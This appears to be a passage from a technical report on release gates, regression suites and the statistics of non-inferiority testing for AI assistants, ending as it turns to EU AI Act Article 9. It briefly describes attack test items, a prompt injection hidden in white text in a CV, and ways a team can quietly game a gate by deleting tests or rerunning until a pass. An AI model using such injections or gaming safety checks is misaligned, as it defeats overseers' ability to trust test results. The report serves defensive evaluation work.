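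The developer should also rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on the old version's published scores. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.5 system card that the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. A model can change noticeably while keeping the same name, and a score from before the change would then be the wrong baseline for judging the next upgrade. In *Large language models for tympanostomy patient education*, researchers questioned three AI systems about ear-tube surgery over 72 days in 2025. ChatGPT-4o's agreement with the clinical guideline fell by about 5.8 percentage points, while the other two systems showed no significant trend. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in the same period and reported 65% to 80% fewer inadequate responses in sensitive conversations, such as those with users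 in distress.

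## A published release gate: what it tests and when it blocks

After comparing a new version with the old one, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate that makes this decision by rule. The paper lists the scores and verdicts of all 38 runs.

The system under test is a chat assistant for marketing analysis, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight specialised agents share tasks such as screening incoming messages, classifying requests, looking up information and writing answers. Only the company's own staff used the assistant during the study. Article 9 would not normally apply to such an assistant, because marketing analysis is unlikely to count as a high-risk use.

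### Five scores and three verdicts

Whenever a developer merged new code into the main version, an automated job ran the new build in a staging environment, a copy of the product that customers cannot reach. The job put a bank of questions to the assistant. Some were ordinary tasks, and others needed several tools or a long conversation. There were also traps, such as questions about features that do not exist, and attacks, such as an order to become a database administrator and print a secret key. The job then calculated five scores:

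| Score | What it measures | Target | Rejection line | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed without a detected fault | at least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context | Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier turns | at least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Latency | Time within which 95% of answers arrived | under 15 seconds | not clear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
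| Safety | Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers that cited a source when they needed one | at least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

If all five scores meet their targets, the verdict is PROMOTE. If any score falls below 70% of its target, the verdict is ROLLBACK, which here means rejecting the build, since no customer has it yet. Otherwise the verdict is HOLD, and engineers examine the build by hand.

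Using a 70% target for every score makes the gate lenient on safety. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would get a HOLD, and engineers could still release it. The gate also compares each build with fixed targets instead of the previous build, so the safety score could drop from 100% to 95% without delaying a release.

The paper's pseudocode applies the 70% rule to latency, where it doesn't work because lower is better. Followed literally, the pseudocode would have promoted none of the 38 builds, because all of them answered in under 15 seconds. The recorded verdicts imply that the software in use did not have this fault, but anyone who copies the design should test the gate as well as the product.

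### Thirty-eight runs in four weeks

The study covered four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, during which the main question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions. The gate returned 36 PROMOTE verdicts, two ROLLBACKs and no HOLDs. Both ROLLBACKs came in the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%, task success was 100% and safety was 97%. By the third run, evidence coverage was 100%.

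Maiorano calls the two rejected builds severe regressions, but the series contains no earlier accepted build to compare them with, so the citation feature may have been unfinished. Blocking them was correct in either case.

Maiorano ran an ablation to find out which checks mattered, applying the rule to the same 38 runs with some scores left out. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 builds, including the two it had rejected. Leaving out the safety score changed no verdicts, and evidence coverage alone would have produced the same 38 verdicts.

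Removing the safety check could not have changed a verdict, because safety never fell below its target. This doesn't mean the check is useless. However, safety was 97% in all nine runs with 59 questions and 96% in all eight runs with 106, so the score never distinguished one build from another on the same set of questions. Safety may have been constant, or the check may have been too coarse to detect changes. Maiorano also recalculates the score using only adversarial tests. This suggests that the original score included ordinary questions, which would dilute any failures.

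The ablation also treats the full gate's verdicts as correct, so it cannot reveal a bad build that all five checks missed. In a separate, more informative comparison, two people and a stronger Gemini model each judged 60 answers without seeing the automated results. The automated checks had failed 20 of them, all for slowness or for errors in routing and measurement. The two people agreed with the checks on 67% and 63% of answers, and one person's agreement was no better than chance. The Gemini judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that had passed, for faults such as invented features and text that broke off.

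A more direct way to test a gate is to give it a build known to be bad. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, did this by removing key safety rules from the prompt of software that sorts customer-support tickets. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the build in both cases. Damage this large is easy to detect, so the developer should also try subtler faults.

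This other gate fails any build that violates policy, whatever its overall score. Under its most cautious weighting, policy compliance counts for 25% of the overall score, so without this rule, a system that broke policy every time could still score 0.75 out of 1. Chishti and colleagues avoid the same problem by scoring each risk category separately.

### What starts a test run

Maiorano's gate ran whenever code changed. It would miss a supplier's update to a hosted model or a new document in a database, since neither changes the developer's code. Zhou's January 2026 framework, which is for regulated software such as clinical research platforms, includes both kinds of change among its triggers for re-testing. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) adds new or changed tools.

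Someone has to connect each trigger to the place where the change happens. In the CV-screening assistant, employers edit their own hiring guidelines, so the vendor's software has to detect those edits. It could start a test run when an employer adds or removes a criterion and ignore spelling corrections. To catch unannounced changes, the tests have to run on a fixed schedule. Zhou also recommends rerunning selected tests on the live system and raising an alert when a test that used to pass starts to fail.

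### Frozen, fresh and held-back cases

Zhou's regression suite is a compact, frozen set of core tasks and past failures that covers factual accuracy, policy, privacy and bias. One kind of privacy test checks whether the assistant can be made to reveal invented names and record numbers planted in the documents. The developer scores each new configuration by the same method used for the stored baseline.

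Freezing the suite makes the results comparable. In Maiorano's study, task success fell as the question bank grew. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder questions but acknowledges that only a fixed set could confirm this. The company could have kept adding questions while reporting results on the original 59 separately.

A frozen test suite becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. Suppose 6 of the CV vendor's 500 name pairs fail, and an engineer adjusts the prompt until all 500 pass. The assistant may now be fairer, or the prompt may just suit those 500 pairs while the failure rate on other CVs is still 1.2%.

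*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) deals with this by splitting the data into three sets. Developers use the first freely and the second to compare designs. They see results from the third, the audit set, only after they have fixed the candidate, the measures and the limits. If they then use an audit result to improve the candidate, the improved version needs new audit cases. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent, and finding new cases for every candidate would be expensive. A small vendor could hold back 100 CV pairs, replace some of them every few months, and move the used ones into the frozen suite.

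Held-back cases show whether developers have tuned the product to the test, but they too become outdated. The vendor therefore also needs fresh cases from recent applications, as *RADE* recommends. These have no stored baseline, so the vendor has to run both the old and the new version on them.

Lonkar also warns that an update can change the style of the answers, which may affect how an automated grader scores them. The vendor should have people check a sample of the grades for each new version, even if the grader did well on the last one.

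### Turning an incident into a test

Maiorano's team added questions to the bank from real internal use, builds the gate had stopped and newly written attacks. Most questions from real use are ordinary, so the team balanced the four kinds of question to keep the bank from becoming too easy.

An incident can be hard to reproduce because the model may answer differently the next time and the data it used may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves part of this problem by recording every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can later replay some of these steps from the record and run the others with new code. In one example, a user wants to trade about $1,000 of stock, but the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's faulty order with the new version of the trading tool and passes only if the tool blocks the sale.

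The tests gave the right result for all six incidents in the study. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. However, they had written the incidents themselves and used simulated models.

Replaying a model's recorded answer is useful for testing a repaired tool, but not a new model or prompt. To test those, the developer has to run the model live several times. Each recording also covers only one input. If an applicant tricks the CV assistant with an instruction hidden in white text, the vendor should add that CV to the suite, along with variants that reword the instruction or put it elsewhere in the file.

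### A small suite for every edit and a full one for larger changes

Maiorano's median run took about seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) reports much longer runs for a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. One full run of its 519 questions takes about three hours. The paper covers 574 runs over 52 days, or about 11 a day, which would take 33 hours of testing per day if all were full runs.

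She and Lin reduced the work by sorting the questions by difficulty, dividing them into equal bands and choosing one question from each band. Estimates based on 200 questions were within 1.4 percentage points of the full score on average, and those based on 100 were within about 2.7. They did not examine how often a subset misses a regression that the full suite would catch.

That omission matters for a safety gate. If an update makes the system fail three particular questions out of 519, a random subset of 200 has a 23% chance of containing none of them. A fixed subset that leaves them out will miss the failures on every run. The small suite should therefore include a test for every serious past incident, even if other tests have to be dropped.

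*AgentAssay* (2026) also saves effort by adjusting the number of repeated trials to how much an agent's behaviour varies. It reports that stable agents need four to seven times fewer trials.

Zhou, like Srivastava, matches the amount of testing to the change. The CV vendor might use a plan like this:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New wording for the written reasons | Small suite, with all serious past incidents and a sample of the name pairs |
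| New filter, tool or ranking method | Full frozen suite |
| New model, or a new use such as promotions | Full suite, held-back and fresh cases, and a new search for attacks |

It is hard to know in advance which changes are minor. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested a real revision to the prompt of an agent that repairs software. The revision mainly clarified when and how the agent should submit finished work, yet the share of problems the agent solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. A different revision raised the share from 37.8% to 62.4%, but the agent did worse on 12 of 60 groups of similar problems. Some of those 12 declines may be chance, because the researchers counted any increase in failures, however small. The study measured coding ability, not safety.

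The size of an edit should therefore determine only where testing begins. Muse and colleagues run a few cases from each group, look for signs of trouble in the agent's logs, and use those signs to decide which groups to test more fully. This method found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order. A vendor can apply a simpler rule and run the full suite whenever the small suite gives an unexpected result. It should also run the full suite periodically, as She and Lin advise, to check how well the small one still represents it.

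### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

A build that passes the gate has succeeded only on cases that somebody thought to include. In shadow running, the new version processes real requests alongside the old one, but users receive only the old version's answers. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses this step for updates to the filters around AI agents, then lets the new filter block requests in a limited rollout before fully activating it.

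*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that upgraded a simulated robot's skills over six rounds. Shadow running revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that were invisible in sandbox tests, which run in isolation. When upgrades were installed without checks, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. With the full set of checks, the rate stayed at zero, but task success was 67.4% instead of 72.9%. These figures may not carry over to chat assistants or hiring software.

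For the CV assistant, the vendor could run a week's applications through both versions and read the ones they score differently. The vendor would have to disconnect the new version from the employer's database, or the trial would record real decisions. Shadow running also can't show how people react to the new version, because recruiters don't see its output. The trial wouldn't show, for example, whether the new version's written reasons make recruiters trust the ranking too much.

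The next step is to release the update to a small share of users. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back immediately if pass rates or user satisfaction fall. Two days may be enough to notice crashes and annoyed users, but it is too short to detect harm that users cannot see, such as lower scores for applicants who took parental leave. The vendor should therefore keep running its bias tests on the live decisions. It should also divide the traffic by vacancy, so that two versions never score applicants for the same job.

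Software can roll back the system automatically if the vendor has set the conditions in advance. The rollback should restore the whole configuration. If the vendor restores last month's prompt but keeps this month's retrieval method, users get a combination that nobody has tested.

In the robot experiment, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade. Lonkar points out that it also cannot reverse actions outside the system. If the assistant has declined an applicant, restoring the old version doesn't undo that decision. The vendor should record which version scored each application so that it can rescore the affected applications and tell the employers.

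### Who may override the gate

Blocking a release creates pressure to bypass the gate. The team may have promised customers a date, or a supplier may be about to retire the old model. None of these papers reports how often people override a gate, so the case for particular rules rests more on reasoning than on data.

In Maiorano's design, the engineering team examines builds placed on HOLD. The engineers understand the faults best, but they also have the most to gain from a release. Zhou recommends separating the people who develop a product from those who validate it, and writing down which results block a release, require review or start an incident response. Zhou warns that without such rules, even good tests may not affect what the company does.

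Lonkar distinguishes performance scores from mandatory checks, such as limits on which data an agent may access. A high task score cannot make up for failing a mandatory check. Each check should have a named owner and a stated consequence for failure. Where a violation would be unacceptable, enforcement should not rely on a learned classifier alone.

The CV vendor could block every build that fails a mandatory check, such as the limit on name-pair failures. If the check was wrong, its owner would correct it and the build would go through the gate again. For other failures, someone outside the development team could approve a release in writing, giving a reason, a limit on how many employers receive it and a deadline for fixing the fault. Stopping a release should be easier than approving one, so anyone on duty could trigger a rollback.

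A team can override the gate without appearing to by deleting an awkward test case, loosening a limit after seeing the result, or rerunning a test whose results vary until it passes. A build that fails the gate 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The vendor should fix the number of runs in advance, count all of them and require approval for changes to the test suite.

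The vendor needs a separate plan for when a supplier retires a model, because it cannot keep the old version if the replacement fails the gate. It should choose between a fallback model and manual screening when the retirement notice arrives, while there is still time to test the alternative.

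## How a gate decides: margins, sample sizes and a worked example

A release gate such as Maiorano's compares a measured rate with a fixed threshold, for instance a safety pass rate of at least 95%. The measured rate is an estimate, and a second test on similar prompts would give a slightly different one. A gate that ignores this can block a change because of a meaningless difference. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which describes a system that proposes and tests safety instructions for a language model, reports such a case. The old version had 1 unsafe answer in 90 and the new one had 1 in 89, because a platform error had lost an answer. The gate rejected the new instruction because the unsafe rate had risen from 1.11% to 1.12%. The developers then changed the gate to compare only cases scored under both versions.

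Chance can also let a harmful change through, which is worse.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show that safety was kept

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the two versions fail equally often. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a difference is called significant if p is below 0.05.

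A result that isn't statistically significant is consistent with no change, but may also be consistent with a serious worsening. If a developer tests 20 prompts before and after a change and failures rise from none to four, the measured failure rate has gone from 0% to 20%, but the rise is not significant (p is about 0.11). If a gate releases every change that shows no significant worsening, developers can therefore pass it more easily by testing less.

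Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculated how often two rules would release an update that lowers a score by 20 points, when the developer tolerates a loss of 5 and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 10. A rule that blocks the update only when the data prove a loss of more than 5 points releases it 56% of the time. A rule that releases it only when the data prove a loss of less than 5 points does so less than 0.1% of the time.

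The rule that demands proof is a non-inferiority test. Before running it, the developer fixes the non-inferiority margin m, the largest worsening it will tolerate. It then estimates the worsening d, which is the new violation rate minus the old one, and the standard error SE. The gate passes the change only if

d + 1.645 × SE < m

The left-hand side is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening. If the true worsening is m or more, the change passes no more than about 5% of the time. More data make the standard error smaller, so testing more gives a harmless update a better chance of passing.

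Drug regulators use the same test to decide whether a new medicine is acceptably close to an established one. The European Medicines Agency recommends a stricter one-sided 97.5% bound and a margin written into the trial plan and justified on both clinical and statistical grounds. It gives no universal formula for the margin. This guidance will be replaced by the agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft whose consultation closed in May 2026.

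For an AI system, the margin has to be justified in terms of the harm it would allow. A margin of one percentage point allows 1,000 more violations in every 100,000 requests like those in the test, and somebody has to be willing to defend that number. Setting the margin in advance also fits the AI Act, which calls for "probabilistic thresholds" defined before testing.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 prompts on the old version of an assistant and finds that 40 answers, or 2.0%, break a rule. With the new version, 52 answers break a rule, or 2.6%. The measured rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the margin is 1 point.

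If the developer treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 0.47 points

where p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates and n is 2,000. The worsening is not significant (p is about 0.21), so a gate that looks only for significant harm would release the new version. The upper bound, however, is 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.47, or about 1.4 points. That is above the margin, and the non-inferiority gate holds the release.

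But the samples are not independent, because both versions answered the same prompts. Sorting the prompts by both results gives more information:

| | New version complies | New version violates |
|---|---|---|
| Old version complies | 1,944 | 16 |
| Old version violates | 4 | 36 |

There are 16 new failures and 4 repairs. The other 1,980 prompts gave the same result twice, so they contribute nothing to the difference between the versions. With b new failures and c repairs, the paired standard error is

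SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 0.22 points

The upper bound falls to 0.6 + 1.645 × 0.22, or about 0.97 points, and the gate passes the change.

Yet the worsening is now statistically significant. If the update had no net effect, each of the 20 prompts whose results changed would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would have a probability of about 0.012. Together, the two results mean that the new version is probably worse than the old one, but probably by less than a point.

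The pass is also fragile, since other defensible methods put the upper bound on the other side of the margin:

| Analysis of the same 2,000 prompts | Upper bound (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, 95% | 1.38 | hold |
| Paired, simple formula, 95% | 0.97 | pass |
| Paired, Tango's score interval, 95% | 1.02 | hold |
| Paired, simple formula, 97.5% | 1.04 | hold |
| Paired, Hoeffding's inequality, 95% | 6.1 | hold |

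The simple formula assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true when 20 results change. Tango's score interval, a standard alternative for paired data, usually works better with small counts. Zhang and colleagues warn that an interval based on the bell curve does not automatically give a guarantee for a sample of limited size. Hoeffding's inequality does, whatever the shape of the errors, but it requires a much larger sample. With the same measured worsening, the developer would need about 374,000 prompts to bring the bound below one point. When Zhang and colleagues used a gate of this kind on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit, it kept the old model in every run, including a series in which further training had raised average accuracy.

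### Which verdict a safety team should want

Holding the release is the right decision here, but the independent-samples formula is a bad reason for it. The formula ignores what the developer knows about each prompt, so a cautious team that preferred it would also hold many harmless updates.

A gate should arguably pass a change that is demonstrably worse but within the margin. The team decided beforehand that a loss below one point was tolerable, perhaps because updates usually bring other benefits, such as a fix for a security hole. A rule against every statistically significant worsening would also become far too strict in a large test. With 200,000 prompts and the same share of changed results, it would block a change for a worsening of 0.05 points.

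On the other hand, a one-point margin allows the violation rate to rise by half, from 2% to 3%, and here the developer has good evidence that it did rise. An increase of 0.6 points means 600 more violations per 100,000 requests. It would be odd for a safety team with that evidence to release the update automatically.

The best verdict is probably to hold the update for review, under a rule written before the test. The gate would pass a change automatically only if the upper bound is below the margin and the worsening is not statistically significant. If the bound is below the margin but the worsening is significant, a person would read the new failures. Reading 16 answers takes little time, and the failures might be trivial wording lapses or share one cause that the developer can fix. An update that changes nothing would face this extra review less than 3% of the time.

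If the team decides after seeing the result that a one-point margin was too generous, it should lower the margin for the next release. Changing the margin or the formula for the current release would let the team choose the verdict it wanted.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Pairing helps most when few results change. The drift statistic D from *RADE* measures how much they change. For a test with only two outcomes, D is the share of new failures plus the share of repairs, here 20 out of 2,000, or 1%. The worsening d is the share of new failures minus the share of repairs, so D can be large while d is zero.

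D also determines the size of the test. For an 80% chance of passing an acceptable update, the developer needs roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / (m − d)²

prompts, where d is now the true worsening. With a margin of one point:

| True worsening | D | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | about 620 |
| none | 10% | about 6,200 |
| 0.6 points | 1% | about 3,900 |

If the two versions were tested on independent samples and the update were truly no worse, the developer would need about 2,400 prompts for each version instead of 620. The last row shows that a much larger test is needed to approve an update that comes close to the margin. A developer who can't run the larger test can improve the update or keep the old version.

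If D were also 1% for the CV vendor's 500 name pairs, the upper bound would be about 0.74 points above the worsening the vendor measured, so a harmless update would pass a one-point margin about 72% of the time.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a quick check for completed tests. The evaluator calculates how many prompts would be needed to detect a gap of the observed size, then divides the number actually used by that figure. In the worked example, detecting the 0.6-point gap with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 2,200 prompts. The ratio is about 0.9, so the test used slightly too few prompts to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

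### The previous version and a fixed anchor

Ten successive releases that each added 0.6 points, like the one in the worked example, would raise the violation rate from 2% to 8%, although each could pass a one-point margin against its predecessor. A gate that instead compared each release with the version the developer originally accepted would usually reject the second release, which would already be 1.2 points worse than that version.

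A gate needs to compare each release with the previous version as well as with the anchor. If the fifth release cuts violations to 0.5% and the sixth brings them back to 2.5%, the sixth is only half a point worse than the anchor but has five times the violation rate of the fifth. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which trains a small model on problems the model sets itself, uses a gate under which accuracy may not fall by more than five points on the held-out tests of any earlier release. A check that was never run counts as failed.

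Drift between consecutive versions is also a poor guide to drift from the anchor. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. On olympiad mathematics, 23% of questions changed reliably between the first two models and 24% between the last two. Only 15% changed between the first model and the last, because some changes reversed. Changes can also accumulate, so the developer has to measure drift from the anchor directly.

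The risk of a wrong verdict also accumulates over successive updates. If ten updates are all just beyond the margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer can divide the 5% among the ten tests, so that each uses 0.5% and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.58. In the worked example, this raises the upper bound to about 1.2 points.

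### Failures that should never happen

For some failures no margin is acceptable, such as the CV assistant showing one employer the applications sent to another. The gate should reject any version that does this even once. Passing such a gate proves less than it appears to. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

so 300 clean trials still allow a rate of about 1%. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time.

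Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists the number of trials without a failure needed to keep the chance of missing a given failure rate below 5%: 299 for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Showing that an update lowered the failure rate takes more trials. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, the chance is 23%.

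A developer who observes no errors in a test should therefore publish the upper limit on the error rate instead of the zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does so for an evaluation method that wrongly admitted none of 20 components. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of wrong admissions, below the 20% it had set beforehand as tolerable.

The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found clear differences in wording and subject. These differences may not matter for attacks, since deliberate attackers don't write like ordinary users, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

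For very rare failures, a determined search gives better evidence than more prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed collection with no harmful response, when testing for a 0.1% harm rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. To learn its success rate, the developer has to try the campaign on a system known to be unsafe. A campaign that succeeds against almost every system, safe or not, would provide very little evidence.

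### Many checks and many candidates

Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of checks. At 0.25% per check, the overall rate falls back to about 5%, but real regressions become harder to detect. Xu and Wu used a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the questions flagged as changed. They also required a question's pass rate to shift by at least 20 percentage points. When they tested the procedure by randomly shuffling the version labels 1,000 times, it produced essentially no false changes. Their three benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, not safety. GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three, but it did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3%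 of the questions in each.

Correcting for many checks can backfire in a gate that releases a change unless it detects harm, because each check then becomes easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that harmed one slice, or group of similar cases, by 2.2 points, when the tolerance was 2. It improved every other slice, and each slice had 512 test cases. They ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices. The harmful update was released in this share of them:

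| Rule for release | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss is within the tolerance | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No harm detected, corrected for the number of slices | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes a non-inferiority test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

This violation barely exceeded the limit, and a larger one would have been easier to catch. The non-inferiority gate needs no correction for the number of slices, because a harmful update has to pass the test in the slice it harms. However, testing more slices makes the gate more likely to reject harmless updates. If a harmless update has an independent 90% chance of passing in each of 20 slices, it passes all of them only 12% of the time.

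Testing many candidates does require a correction. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 updates that were all slightly too harmful and released any that passed at the 5% level. This released a harmful update in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 reduced the figure to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data, and testing only that one, also kept the error rate near its target.

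Tuning an update against the same 2,000 prompts until it passes is a slower form of the same mistake, and the usual 5% error rate no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues, like Lonkar, require new data after a failed attempt unless the plan allowed for repeated tests from the start.

### Random answers and related prompts

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, some of the 16 new failures in the worked example may be accidents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers typically adds more error than the choice of questions. Running each prompt k times and averaging the results reduces only the part due to random answers:

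SE² = (B + W/k) / n

Here B is the variance from true differences between the two versions across prompts, and W is the variance from random answers. If W makes up four fifths of the total in the worked example, running each prompt four times lowers the standard error from 0.22 to 0.14 points. With the same measured worsening, the upper bound falls from 0.97 to 0.83 points. Using 8,000 different prompts once each takes the same number of runs and lowers the standard error further, to 0.11 points. Repeated runs are most useful when good prompts are scarce or when the developer needs to know which prompts have changed. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and flagged 25% of those that had not.

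Comparing a version with itself, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, also checks the whole procedure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 40 model configurations each answered every question twice. In a test of self-interested behaviour, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The paper also reports the smallest change each test could detect 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors), which ranged from about 3 points in the most precise test to 23 points in one with only 35 harmful requests. A developer who found "no change" in the 35-request test could have missed a very large one.

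Even a precise test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. In the same study, a Qwen model was trained on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the model reasoned before answering the self-interest questions, its share of aligned answers was 1.2 points lower than the copy's, which was within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points lower. A developer whose customers can switch off reasoning should therefore run the gate in both modes.

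Many test suites contain several versions of the same prompt, and these tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

1 + (g − 1)ρ

where g is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 2,000 prompts were really 200 templates with ten variants each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The standard error would rise from 0.22 to 0.31 points and the upper bound to about 1.1, so the gate would hold the release.

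*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, handles this by resampling whole families of prompts when it calculates an interval. *The Frontier Must Grow* counts each family once in its significance test. If the 16 new failures came from three families and the 4 repairs from two, that test would compare three with two, and the difference would not be significant. The developer should still read the failures, because three families of prompts that used to be safe now cause violations.

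Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a family, so a report should make clear whether it counted prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give how many were harmful. Readers can estimate how many prompts produce harmful answers, but not how often a user would receive one.

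### When the judge changes

When the judge model changes between two versions, the developer has to regrade the old answers with the new judge. Suppose that in the worked example, the old judge found the 40 violations in the old version's answers, and a new, stricter judge graded the new version. If the new judge then regraded the old answers and found 50 violations, the measured worsening would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 points.

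Using the same judge for both versions removes errors that affect both equally. It doesn't help if the update changes something the judge can't detect, such as a subtly wrong medical statement.

With a live system, the developer has no fixed pair of versions to grade again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes setting aside answers that people have rated and having the current judge score one of them at regular intervals. The answers stay the same, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ratings, the judge has changed. Li tested the method on two datasets, one of helpfulness ratings and one of summary ratings, using 200 reference answers and rescoring one after every five new items. When Li silently replaced the judge with another Gemini model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other.

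With only 50 reference answers and one check in every 20 items, it detected the problem in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the sparser checks also led to the false conclusion that the product was at fault in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. A developer acting on that alarm might have rolled back a healthy system.

### Looking at results before the test ends

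The upper bound in the worked example is valid for a single check, made after a number of prompts fixed in advance. A developer who checks after every hundred prompts, and stops as soon as the bound drops below the margin, has many chances to pass by luck. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that ordinary intervals may fail under this kind of monitoring. When Li repeated a common significance test after every new observation of a judge that never changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. Weekly regression tests have the same problem. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, 52 independent tests of an unchanged system have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

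Sequential tests let the tester check the results repeatedly as trials come in. Many of them work like a bet against the claim that the system is unsafe. To test whether a system fails at least 1% of the time, the tester starts with a stake of 1, divides it by 0.99 after every clean trial, and loses it all after a failure. If the system really fails 1% of the time, the bet is fair, meaning that the stake stays the same on average. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore stop when the stake reaches 20 and reject the claim with at most a 5% risk of error.

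That takes 299 trials without a failure, the same number as in Kaur's calculation. A tester who stakes only part of the money each time needs more trials but can continue after an occasional failure. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), tests of this type also stay valid when an auditor chooses the next case based on earlier results.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports that a sequential test, which can stop early, has a boundary about twice as high as the ordinary one, so it needs roughly four times as many prompts for a difference of the same size. Clear cases finish much sooner, though. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, tested a sequential gate on recorded runs in which a small model repeatedly rewrote its own system prompt. In each round, the gate compared several candidates with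 the current prompt on the same tasks, and it could require a gain on some tasks and non-inferiority on others. It took the tasks in random order and reused scores from earlier rounds. On average it needed 19.4% of the scores to reach a decision, and it made no wrong decisions.

Wang and colleagues also divide one overall limit on the chance of a wrong verdict among all the rounds, so the risk doesn't build up over a long series of updates. Their guarantee covers only the scores on that fixed set of tasks. A prompt tuned for many rounds on the same tasks may still do worse on new ones, so a developer using the method should keep some fresh cases for the final test.

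## Article 9 of the EU AI Act: what a continuous process requires

Article 9 of the AI Act may oblige the provider of a high-risk system, such as the CV-screening assistant, to run a release gate that can stop harmful changes.

The Act's articles bind providers, while its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, help courts interpret them but create no duties. Scholars and law firms have interpreted Article 9, but no court has ruled on their interpretations because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

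### Article 9 paragraph by paragraph

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 9 has ten paragraphs, none of which the 2026 amendments changed.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. Paragraph 2 describes this system as a process that the provider plans and runs throughout the product's entire lifecycle, with "regular systematic review and updating". The process has four steps:

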